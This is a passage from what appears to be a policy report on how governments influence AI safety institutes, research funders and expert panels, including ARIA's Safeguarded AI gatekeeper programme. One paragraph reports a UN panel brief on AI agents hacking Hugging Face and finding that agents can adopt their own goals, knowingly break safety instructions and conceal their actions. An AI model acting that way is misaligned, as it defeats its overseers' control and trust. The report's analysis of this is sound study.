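Another part of the section might be more helpful to a researcher whose question is awkward for the government. Ministers must also have regard to a reasonable balance of funding between the research councils, which mostly pay for particular projects, and Research England, which gives universities block funding. A university can spend its block funding on work that no minister or council has approved, although it may prefer to spend it on laboratories that already attract grants.

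The Haldane principle covers decisions about individual research proposals, so it did not apply when the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, interfered with who advised UKRI, a research funder. In October 2023 she published a letter asking UKRI to close an advisory group on equality because of its members' social media posts about the war in Gaza. UKRI suspended the group. An investigation later cleared the members, and Donelan's department paid £15,000 in damages to one of them.

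### Constitutional freedom in Germany

Article 5 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees freedom of research. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1973 that the article protects individual researchers from interference and also obliges the state to organise publicly funded science so that they remain free. Because the protection is constitutional, a German minister cannot abolish it with an ordinary act of parliament, whereas a British government with a majority could abolish a similar protection that way.

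The Max Planck Society, which runs more than 80 research institutes, combines this right with core funding. It is a private association that gets most of its money from the federal government and the states. Its scientists elect new institute directors, who choose their own subjects and staff. A minister who disliked a study could not respond by cancelling a grant or dismissing a director. The arrangement protects funding, appointments, choice of subject and publication. Some of the society's researchers already work on AI safety.

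The Max Planck arrangement suits exploratory research better than urgent testing, since no one can order an institute director to examine a new AI model at short notice. It also covers only part of German public research. Ministries run their own institutes, such as the Robert Koch Institute for public health, whose staff work under ministry supervision. A German equivalent of AISI inside a ministry would be supervised in the same way.

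Constitutional protection of academic freedom did not stop German officials from considering retaliation. In 2024 hundreds of academics signed an open letter criticising the police clearance of a protest camp at a Berlin university. Officials at the research ministry asked for a review of whether the ministry could cut the signatories' funding. Journalists obtained emails about the request, and the minister, who denied ordering the review, removed her most senior official for universities. There is no sign that any signatory lost a grant, but academics now knew that the ministry had considered cutting the signatories' funding.

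Hungary's constitution also guarantees freedom of research, but in 2019 parliament took the Academy of Sciences' research institutes away from the Academy and gave them to a new network. The government nominated half the members of the network's governing board, which gave it influence over appointments and money, although parliament banned no research.

### Long budgets and endowments

A multi-year budget protects a research body from the yearly threat of a cut. The German federal and state governments have agreed to raise the Max Planck Society's funding by 3% a year until 2030. Evidence on grant length suggests that researchers with such security take more risks and produce more important work, though mostly after several years.

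The protection from a multi-year settlement weakens as renewal approaches, and a minister can use the next settlement as leverage long before then. Kyle mentioned a review of the Turing Institute's long-term funding only about a year into its five-year deal. Money that a legislature has approved is not entirely safe either. In August 2025 the Trump administration held back about $4 billion of foreign aid that Congress had approved, so late in the financial year that the authority to spend it would expire. The Supreme Court allowed this while the legal dispute continued.

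An institute with an endowment lives on the returns from invested money, so it does not need its funding renewed, but endowments are expensive. If an institute can safely spend 4% of its endowment each year, replacing AISI's £66 million budget would take £1.65 billion. Replacing the American centre's $10 million would take $250 million, which a large foundation or a single act of Congress could provide. Britain has a precedent in Nesta, an innovation body that Parliament set up in 1998 with an endowment from the National Lottery and that became an independent charity in 2012.

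An endowment has two drawbacks for AI risk research. Its income grows slowly, while the cost of testing AI systems may rise quickly, so an institute that could afford good tests when it was founded might not be able to later. An endowment also frees bad researchers from scrutiny along with good ones.

Governments can still pressure an endowed institution. Harvard has the largest university endowment in the world, but donors have restricted much of it to particular uses. When the administration froze more than $2 billion of Harvard's federal research money in 2025, the university could not easily replace it. That summer Congress also raised the tax on the investment income of the richest universities from 1.4% to as much as 8%.

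### The right to publish

Grant contracts can protect researchers' right to publish. A good clause would include the fixed comment period that Holman proposed, after which researchers can publish even if the funder has not replied. The funder could ask them to remove a specific detail on security grounds but would have to explain the request, and someone outside the ministry would settle disputes.

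The security exception is the hardest part to write for AI risk research, because almost any finding about a dangerous ability relates to security. An exception for "information relevant to national security" would let a ministry withhold an entire assessment. A narrower exception, for details that would help someone carry out an attack, would cover the instructions that made a model write harmful code, but not the fact that it wrote the code or how often it succeeded. It would also help if researchers had the right to say publicly that the funder has removed something, as METR can under its agreement with Anthropic.

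The United States has had a similar rule for universities since 1985, when President Reagan issued a directive on basic research. Under it, researchers may publish unclassified results without restriction, and an agency that needs secrecy should classify the work formally. In the years after the September 2001 attacks, universities complained that agencies were adding contract clauses that required approval before publication, even for unclassified work. A university that refused such a clause would lose the funding.

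Publication clauses do not help scientists who work inside a ministry, because the ministry owns their findings. AISI's staff would need an equivalent right to publish in a statute, or at least in a published agreement between the institute and its department.

### Integrity rules and whistleblowers

Many government agencies also have scientific integrity rules, which forbid officials to suppress or alter findings for political reasons. In principle they protect publication inside government, where contracts cannot. Their weakness is enforcement. In September 2019, for example, Trump wrongly said that a hurricane threatened Alabama, and local government forecasters corrected him. Their parent agency, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, then rebuked them in an unsigned statement. An independent panel found in 2020 that the agency's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had violated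 its integrity policy. He kept his job, and in 2025 Trump made him the agency's permanent head.

The finding at least put the interference on record. But the panel could not impose a penalty, and the officials who could owed their jobs to the president whose claim had started the dispute. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to drop the Biden administration's changes to their integrity policies and to put a senior official chosen by the agency head in charge of dealing with violations. The American testing centre is part of the same department as the weather forecasters.

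Whistleblower laws protect the person who reveals interference, but not the finding. In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 lets workers claim compensation if an employer punishes them for revealing a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health or safety, or the concealment of any of these. An AISI scientist who revealed that a minister had hidden evidence of a dangerous model might qualify, but one who revealed only that a minister had delayed an embarrassing report probably would not. The act gives no protection if the disclosure is a crime, as some leaks are under the Official Secrets Act.

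American law is more specific, and since 2012 has protected federal employees who reveal censorship of research or technical information, if they reasonably believe the censorship breaks the law, abuses authority or endangers the public. Their appeals go to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Trump dismissed a member in February 2025, and the board later went several months without enough members to decide cases. Since *Slaughter*, presidents can probably dismiss its members at will, so a whistleblower who accuses the White House may depend on board members it can replace.

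### Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency

Britain has already combined several of these safeguards in the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds AI risk research. ARIA supports projects that are likely to fail but could be very valuable. In 2021 Amanda Solloway, then science minister, said she would not give it a fixed remit because this would favour "short-term political priorities" over expert judgement, according to Research Professional News' *Advanced Research and Invention Agency will meet UK's 'obligation'*.

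The UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* makes ARIA a separate legal body and not an agent of the Crown, so its staff are not civil servants. ARIA may support any scientific research, in Britain or abroad, and may give particular weight to work with a high risk of failure. Ministers cannot dissolve it until February 2032, ten years after the act passed, and even then they would have to consult ARIA and win a vote in both Houses.

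The act protects ARIA's executives better than its chair. The minister appointed the first chief executive, but since then the chair has appointed the executives after consulting the other non-executive members. The minister can veto an appointment or remove an executive only on national security grounds. A chief executive can serve at most two terms of up to five years each. But the minister appoints the chair and can remove them on any grounds that "the Secretary of State considers appropriate". A minister who wanted a different chief executive could therefore appoint a more obliging chair, then wait for the post to fall vacant or encourage the new chair to make the change sooner.

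Ministers can also attach conditions to ARIA's grant, and the act sets no minimum sum. They can demand almost any information from the agency, even if it is confidential, and can give it binding directions whenever they consider it "necessary or expedient" for national security. The act does not require them to publish a direction or tell Parliament about it. A body that studies whether AI can break into power stations would be much more exposed to this power than one that funds telescope research, which might never be affected. Parliament also left ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act, so journalists cannot use that law to make the agency disclose what ministers have asked for.

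The government promised ARIA more freedom in a separate document, DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which gave the agency "maximum autonomy" over its choice of research and said that ARIA, not ministers, would decide its portfolio. But a department can amend an agreement like this without a vote. Two months after publishing it, DSIT added a sentence telling ARIA to have regard to Britain's climate targets. The addition was mild and expressly preserved ARIA's freedoms, but a later government could use the same procedure to restrict them.

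### What became of Safeguarded AI

ARIA's main programme on AI risk, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million and began in mid-2024 under the software engineer David Dalrymple. It originally aimed to let AI systems act in critical settings only when they could prove mathematically that their plans were safe. If an AI system helped to balance an electricity grid, for example, engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as a limit on how much the system may raise the risk of a blackout. The AI would have to prove that its plan met the specification, and a simple program that engineers trusted would check the proof before the plan took effect. ARIA called this a gatekeeper.

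The programme had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, AI systems that could use those tools, and trials in real industries. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the main competition for the second part shortly before applications were due to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway, and that he expected to choose no winners. He told this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed in a call soon afterwards.

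ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools. It later also dropped the second phase of the industrial trials and concentrated on cyber security, while existing trial projects continued to their planned end, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director in 2026, and he stayed as an adviser. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

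ARIA does not mention ministers in its account of the change. The new focus on cyber security matches the government's priorities, as the Turing Institute's does, but ARIA's scientists gave specific technical reasons for it. They decided in a few conversations, whereas a ministry would probably have needed months. Ammann gave a second reason in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The programme had also hoped to build international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, and that agreement had become less likely. ARIA therefore gave up the aim that would have restricted companies and governments most. If a ministry had run the programme, people would have had good reason to suspect political pressure, and the ministry would have struggled to prove them wrong.

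ARIA's freedom did not extend to the researchers it funds. Teams that had spent months applying to the cancelled competition lost their chance of a grant because three or four people changed their minds. The decision may well have been right, but it shows that an independent funder can change course as abruptly as a minister.

ARIA's safeguards against conflicts of interest worked less well. When Matt Clifford, its chair, took his post at Anthropic, ARIA was paying to use Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that the responsible department had reviewed the arrangement and agreed that he would withdraw from decisions where he had a conflict. The arrangement lasted five days before he announced his resignation, and the minister then asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. There is no evidence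 that Clifford did anything improper. But the department that could have stopped the arrangement had approved it, and pressure from a parliamentary committee did more to end it than the formal review.

### Canada's arrangement with CIFAR

Canada divided the work of its AI safety institute between the government and a charity when it launched the institute in November 2024. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, took charge of research on government priorities such as cyber security and national security. The charity, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), took charge of investigator-led research, according to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024). CIFAR decides which proposals to fund with the government's money.

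The government has committed C$27 million to CIFAR from November 2024 to March 2029, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions*. The entry lists the results the ministry expects, including more trained researchers and useful knowledge for policymakers, but no particular findings.

Academics also made the early decisions about scope. The co-directors, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, chose to begin with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, privacy and discrimination, rather than possible threats to human survival. Britain removed bias from AISI's remit in the same month that they included it in theirs. The co-directors excluded the environmental effects of AI to save money. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reports that the programme's work will generally be open to the public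 and that nine other people sit with the co-directors on a research council. Most are from universities and the national AI institutes, but at least one is from the National Research Council.

The projects have been small. Ten researchers received C$100,000 each for one year in 2025, and CIFAR's *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026) reports a total of C$2.4 million for 12 projects. At that rate CIFAR would spend less than half of the C$27 million by 2029, though it has announced more projects since. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four of these joined the British-led Alignment Project in February 2026, with up to C$165,000 a year each. A later group of eight includes work on Indigenous data sovereignty and on protecting democratic processes, subjects that could lead researchers to criticise the state. But one-year grants give researchers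 little of the security that made the Howard Hughes scientists more adventurous.

The arrangement mainly protects the selection of projects. Ministers kept control of the total sum and its renewal, and they assigned national security research to their own laboratory from the start. CIFAR also runs Canada's national AI strategy for the government, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with ministers, which may matter as 2029 approaches. CKPG Today's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025) reported that the government was already prioritizing the economic benefits of AI by June 2025. The grants still went ahead, which suggests that the agreement was working.

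### Proposals in Congress

American legislators have been trying to establish the testing centre in law since before it was first renamed. In 2024 the House science committee approved a bill to establish such a centre, but it never became law. In February 2026 senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced another bill, which would authorise the centre to develop voluntary standards with industry, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

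The AI Security and Innovation Act has more support in the House. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026 with members of both parties, and the House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to none. It would write the centre's existing work into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million a year. Members wanted more, and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, thought the right figure might be higher still, but a House rule barred the committee from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Congress would also still have to vote the money each year, because authorisation only permits the funding.

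The stated purpose of the 2024 version of the bill was American leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. The U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) keeps the aim of leadership in evaluating AI systems but omits those words. The older wording would have made it harder for officials to drop safety from the centre's work. If the new bill becomes law, its vaguer remit will be as firmly fixed as the stronger one would have been.

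Obernolte and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, also drafted a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. It would give the centre $300 million over three years and let it pay technical experts more than normal government salaries, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would also move the centre out of NIST, though not out of the Commerce Department, and have it license private organisations that audit AI models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. The draft would override many state AI laws, and Transformer reported in July that Democratic opposition to this provision had all but ended the bill's chances in that Congress. The two had tried to pass parts of it separately instead.

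Moving the centre might not make it more independent. Transformer reports that some members of Congress see a conflict between the Commerce Department's main task of promoting economic growth and the centre's safety work. The AI Security and Innovation Act would order a study of moving the centre to another Commerce office or making it a standalone agency within the department. Members have also discussed the Departments of Energy, War and State. The War Department buys AI for military use, so the centre's testers would be examining their employer's purchases. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience with secret research, but it also has its own agreements with AI companies. The head of a standalone agency would report directly to a cabinet secretary, without NIST's scientific managers in between. Licensing auditors, as planned, would probably be an exercise of executive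 power, in which case *Slaughter* would allow the president to dismiss the director at will.

*AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), from AIP's tracker of science legislation, lists the vote of 25 June as the bill's latest step. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Testing the safeguards on four events

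Three of the events in the table have happened to the American centre: the removal of Burns, the changes to its purpose in 2025 and the reported halt to publication in June 2026. The fourth, a withdrawn budget, has not happened there, although Congress did much the same to the CDC's gun research in 1996.

| Event | Would have stopped it | Would have delayed it | Would have made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
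| A dismissed director | In Britain, a fixed term with removal only by Parliament; in the United States, possibly nothing since *Slaughter* | A board that appoints the head; Senate approval of a successor | A duty to give the legislature written reasons |
| A rewritten remit | Core funding with free choice of subjects, as at the Max Planck Society | A statute that names the subjects; a funding agreement like CIFAR's, until it expires | A duty to publish every ministerial direction |
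| A halted publication | A statutory duty to publish by a deadline, with a narrow security exception | Integrity rules, if someone outside the agency enforces them | Whistleblower protection; a right to announce that a report exists |
| A withdrawn budget | An endowment | A budget over several years | A separate vote on the body's money |

The Haldane principle is missing from the table because none of the four events is a decision on an individual research proposal. Integrity rules and whistleblower laws might have put the June 2026 halt and its reasons on record. Instead, the public had to rely on anonymous officials.

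A duty to give reasons is easy to write into law, but it may not restrain a government that is willing to break the law. American law requires the president to notify Congress 30 days before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and abuse inside an agency. Trump removed more than a dozen without notice in January 2025. A judge ruled in September that the removals were illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors general, partly because Trump could then have given notice and removed them again 30 days later.

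Even ARIA, which has more legal protection than AISI or the American centre, would pass only some of these tests. A minister could not dismiss its chief executive without claiming a threat to national security, but could replace the chair. Changing its functions would take a new act, though conditions on its grant could push it towards particular subjects. A national security direction could stop publication the same day. A minister could also cut its grant to almost nothing. ARIA would then still exist in law until at least February 2032, but it could not start new research.

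## Expert panels that governments convene, and who approves their words

Unlike AISI and ARIA, expert panels have very few staff, offices or funds for a minister to cut. Most panel members are academics who keep their university posts and summarise other researchers' findings part-time, so a minister who dislikes their conclusions has little control over their salaries. Governments convene panels because ministers cannot read thousands of papers, and because a joint summary is harder to dismiss than a single study. Governments influence a panel mainly through its membership and its text.

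### From mandate to publication

Before a panel starts work, governments decide in its mandate what it may cover. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) restricts the UN's new AI panel to the non-military domain, so its members may not assess autonomous weapons, no matter how dangerous they consider them.

Governments nominate members, appoint them, or both. A government that cannot change a text may still be able to choose people who are unlikely to write anything it dislikes. The members or a team of writers draft the report. Governments rarely write any of it, but they may employ the secretariat, the staff who organise meetings, collect comments and coordinate edits. During review, governments comment on the drafts, and the authors' freedom depends on whether they may reject those comments. Some panels also need governments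 to approve the text, which gives each objection much more force. Finally, a host government can choose when to publish the report, and can promote it or ignore it.

Outsiders can see only part of this influence. Mandates and member lists are normally public, but comments on drafts often stay private, and readers cannot see which sentences the writers cut to avoid a dispute.

### Line by line at the climate panel

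Governments have more formal power over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, than over any of the AI panels. They elect the scientists who run it, agree on each report's outline and nominate candidate authors, from whom the elected scientists choose. Hundreds of authors write long chapters and answer comments from other experts and from governments. Oweke, a former negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a full cycle takes six to seven years.

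Governments accept the chapters as a whole, but they approve each line of the summary for policymakers, the part that ministers and journalists read. Their delegates meet the authors behind closed doors for about a week and work through the text until nobody objects. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, so governments can more easily keep a true statement out of the summary than put a false one in.

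If 120 governments attend and each independently has a 1% chance of objecting to a given sentence, the chance that none objects is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. Delegates would then reopen about seven sentences in ten, even though each government accepted 99% of the text. In practice, governments object in blocs and most objections end in rewording, but the calculation shows why approval by consensus is slow.

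The most careful measurements come from *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016), which compared drafts with approved versions. Summaries generally grew during government review and approval, by 17% to 53% in recent reports, and ended up as readable as other professionally edited summaries. The study followed one summary through every stage and found that its authors made most of the changes before the final session, mainly for clarity and rigour. Changes during the session focused more on policy relevance, fuller examples and the nuances of expert judgement. Some of the study's authors had helped run an IPCC working group, so they had reason to think well of the process.

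Mach and colleagues also found that summaries shrank when a subject was politically sensitive and governments could not agree. The best-known example is the April 2014 session in Berlin on reducing emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates had deleted almost 75% of the summary's text on his subject. They would approve only wording that made no government uncomfortable. In the same session, governments removed figures that grouped countries by income and showed how much of the recent growth in emissions came from middle-income countries.

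The cuts in Berlin mostly concerned which countries were responsible and what their agreements had achieved. The deleted material stayed in the full report, but governments had removed it from the part that ministers were most likely to read. In a similar session on AI, governments would probably agree easily on how quickly models improve, but not on whose models are the most dangerous or which governments have failed to regulate them.

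Defenders of approval reply that it binds governments to the result. A minister whose own officials agreed to every sentence cannot easily dismiss the findings as the opinion of activists, and negotiators can start from facts they have all accepted. In October 2018 governments approved the IPCC's summary on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, but two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference in Katowice "welcome" the report. Approval had made it awkward for them to dispute the findings, but it did not oblige them to endorse the report or act on it.

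### The International AI Safety Report

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives its chair, Yoshua Bengio, the final decision on its scope, choice of writers and wording. Each country at the Bletchley summit could nominate one adviser, and so could the UN. The advisers comment on drafts, and the chair and the secretariat try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides, and an adviser who still disagrees can have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix.

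Governments still had plenty of opportunity to comment. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists 33 advisers, about half of whom worked for ministries or other official bodies, including the US Commerce Department. Bengio wrote that it was important to him that the British government had agreed to "complete independence" for the writers. Their independence therefore began as a promise by the government that commissioned them, although the published procedures make that promise harder to withdraw quietly.

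The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), states that its writers jointly had full discretion over the content and that the advisers gave "technical feedback only". The British Crown owns the copyright. The secretariat consisted of nine people from AISI and five from Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. Under the published procedures, the secretariat collates the advisers' comments, coordinates edits and advises the chair on how to make the text suitable for policymakers, so AISI's staff are well placed to influence the report. No public evidence suggests that they have used this position to soften anything.

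Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from the second edition to concentrate on risks that arise in the most capable systems. They said they had consulted widely and that a narrower report would complement the UN's panel. The change also brought the report closer to the remit of AISI, from which Peter Kyle had removed bias a year earlier. The stated reasons are enough to explain the decision, and the chair had the authority to make it. But bias and privacy are the subjects most likely to raise questions about how governments use AI on their own citizens, and outsiders cannot tell whether the secretariat's employer had any view on leaving them out.

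The report appears much faster than the IPCC's because its writers control the text. Its two editions came out about a year apart, and the writers published two updates on major developments in between. Governments could hardly have approved four texts line by line in that time.

### The UN's AI panel

When governments negotiated the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, developing countries wanted some administrative guidance from governments and a larger role in nominating experts. Oweke recounts that richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting resolution contains no procedure for governments to approve the panel's text. The UN Secretary-General recommends 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years in their personal capacity. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer,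 and UN staff cannot serve.

Member states have no later chance to block the panel's findings, so their disputes centred on its existence and membership. The UN General Assembly created the panel without a vote in August 2025. By February 2026 the Secretary-General had chosen 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, and the United States demanded a recorded vote on them. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because it believed Russia's nominee had close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

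The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report covers seven areas, one of which is human rights, information and democracy. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters that it had included findings only where there was broad scientific consensus (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). Scientists who follow such a rule can soften a text without government involvement. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the panel presented a smooth consensus and noted only that "no member endorses every point". Readers therefore cannot see where the members disagreed or how many dissented.

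*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) is a short brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel issued it in September, about two months after the attack. It found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Under the IPCC's procedure, an American delegate could have contested each of these findings, and the brief would probably still have been in negotiation when the next incident happened. To publish this quickly, the panel had to release the brief as an advance unedited version. Oweke notes that such briefs also receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

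Governments can still influence the panel through its money and its staff. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel named Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, as its funders, but gave no amounts or conditions. The secretariat sits in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has policies of its own to promote. According to Oweke, member states had been unwilling to give that office the job. He also counts four members whose main employers are large American technology companies, so the panel may be closer to industry than to governments. Members had to disclose conflicts of interest when they were nominated, but Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the preliminary report.

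In February, Britain urged the UN panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. Five months later, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for much the same thing. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN body that first recommended creating the panel, so the criticism comes from a supporter of the panel. Tucker and colleagues also think the preliminary report's emphasis on catastrophic risk mirrors the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Bengio leads both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report. The two bodies may therefore make similar judgements about what matters, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people led them.

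### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union's scientific panel has the narrower job of helping to enforce the AI Act on companies that make general-purpose models. The European Commission selects up to 60 experts. The act requires them to be independent of AI providers, publish declarations of interest, and neither seek nor take instructions from anyone. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send a formal alert to the Commission's AI Office, which may then investigate the company.

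No single minister or commissioner can remove these protections, because they are part of EU law. Officials have more influence over procedure. Under the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), members adopt their rules by simple majority, but only on a proposal from the secretariat and with its agreement. The AI Office runs the secretariat, so it can block a change in how the experts vote, although it cannot dictate their findings. The rules must also cover a "silence procedure", in which a text usually passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. This would let the panel send an alert quickly, but busy members might let through something they had not read.

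The AI Office also has no duty to act on an alert. If it decided that investigating a popular model would be politically awkward, the experts could complain but could not order an investigation.

| | Climate panel (IPCC) | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the subject | Governments agree each outline | The chair | The General Assembly sets the limits | The AI Act |
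| Who chooses the authors | Scientists whom governments have elected, mostly from governments' nominees | The chair | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The European Commission |
| Who has the final say on the text | Governments, for the summary | The chair | The members | The members |
| Who supplies the staff | The IPCC's own secretariat and host governments | AISI and Mila | A UN policy office | The EU's AI Office |
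| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | About a year | A year | No fixed cycle |

### David Nutt and the British rules on advisers

Members of government expert panels may lose their place if they contradict a minister. A 1971 law created Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs and requires ministers to consult it before they reclassify a drug, but not to follow its advice. In 2008 the council advised keeping cannabis in class C, the group with the lightest penalties, but the government moved it up to class B. Early in 2009 ministers also rejected the council's advice to move ecstasy down from class A.

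David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the council. In October 2009 a research centre published a lecture in which he criticised the decision on cannabis and argued that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than several illegal drugs, including cannabis and ecstasy. The home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him within days, arguing that Nutt could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Five other council members had resigned by mid-November.

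Johnson's argument deserves some weight. Parliament had left the decision to ministers, and they may stop privately consulting a chair who attacks their policy in public. But Nutt had not leaked confidential advice, and he was speaking about evidence in his own field. The post was unpaid, so Johnson could not threaten his income. The dismissal removed Nutt from the one body that ministers had a legal duty to consult, but it did not silence him. He set up an independent committee on drugs with money from a hedge fund manager, and in 2010 published a study in *The Lancet* that ranked alcohol as the most harmful drug in Britain overall.

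In March 2010 the British government published principles for dealing with independent scientific advisers. Advisers may publish their research and explain their advice in public, even when it contradicts government policy, if they respect normal confidentiality and make clear in what capacity they are speaking. The advisory body decides when to publish its advice, after discussing the timing with the government. Ministers should not reject advice before it is published, and should explain their reasons when they depart from it. The ministerial code tells ministers to have regard to the principles, but the code is not law, and the prime minister judges breaches of it.

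The drugs council has since contradicted ministers without a repeat of the Nutt affair. In March 2023, for example, it advised against bringing nitrous oxide (laughing gas) under the 1971 law. The government brought it under the law that November anyway, and the chair stayed in his post. This is encouraging, but one calm disagreement does not show how a minister would treat an adviser who campaigned as openly as Nutt did. The principles also say that neither side should act to undermine mutual trust, and Johnson could have used that clause against Nutt. Ministers also kept control of appointments, and in 2011 Parliament removed the legal requirement that the council include scientists from particular fields.

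The principles cover outside experts on advisory committees but not civil servants. A professor serving on a British AI committee could therefore criticise government policy in a lecture, but an AISI scientist with the same evidence would need permission.

### What the authors' control has cost

Independence from governments may have reduced the influence of Bengio's group. The first full edition of its report came out just before the Paris summit of February 2025, which France had turned into an "AI Action Summit" about innovation and investment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes discussion of the report as "relegated to a back room". Governments might have felt more obliged to discuss the report if they had negotiated every line.

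But France's government had already nominated an adviser for the report, and its minister for AI had signed a foreword with Peter Kyle that called the report a landmark. The same government organised the summit and wanted to attract investors that week. Government approval of the report would probably not have changed that priority, just as it did not lead the Katowice climate summit to welcome the IPCC's report.

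A US Commerce Department official was among the advisers to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, but the 2026 edition lists no American nominee. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, confirmed that the American government commented on earlier drafts and then declined to support the final version. It is not known whether officials objected to the content or were simply leaving international bodies. If they disliked particular passages, an approval session would have let them demand changes, and they might then have accepted the rest. But in January 2026 the administration also announced that the United States would leave the IPCC, even though it could veto the text there and had helped approve every summary for three decades.

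Approval might still have helped with other governments. A delegate who has spent a week arguing over a summary knows it well and can explain it to a minister, whereas an adviser who sends in comments may never read the final version. No AI panel has used the climate panel's procedure, so nobody can measure this benefit. The writers also avoid policy recommendations, which makes the report easier for governments to accept but easier to ignore. Bengio told Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio*, that the pace of AI advances "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

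One compromise would let governments comment publicly on a report without letting them cut anything from it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that a council of advisers should be able to review the UN panel's report and add footnotes. The International AI Safety Report already lets its advisers record dissent this way. An objecting government would have to put its name to the objection, and readers could judge whether it rested on evidence. However, companies could quote a hostile footnote from a major government as proof that the science was unsettled.

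The loss of American support did little practical harm to the 2026 report. Many of its writers worked at American universities, and its listed industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. British support would be much harder to replace. AISI supplied nine of the 14 people in the secretariat, and the published procedures were written for the first report, so a minister could end the series by not commissioning another. Bengio could then look for a foundation to pay for the staff, and anyone could reuse the text of the existing editions under their open licence. But a charity would find it harder to persuade more than 30 governments and international organisations to nominate advisers.

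The UN panel depends less on any one state, since the United States could not defeat it by voting against it. Its weakness is funding, because the resolution provides UN staff support only within existing resources and relies on voluntary contributions for the rest. The panel's next annual report is due before a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in the session that begins that September, which will give governments that dislike the report their first formal opportunity to change the panel's mandate.
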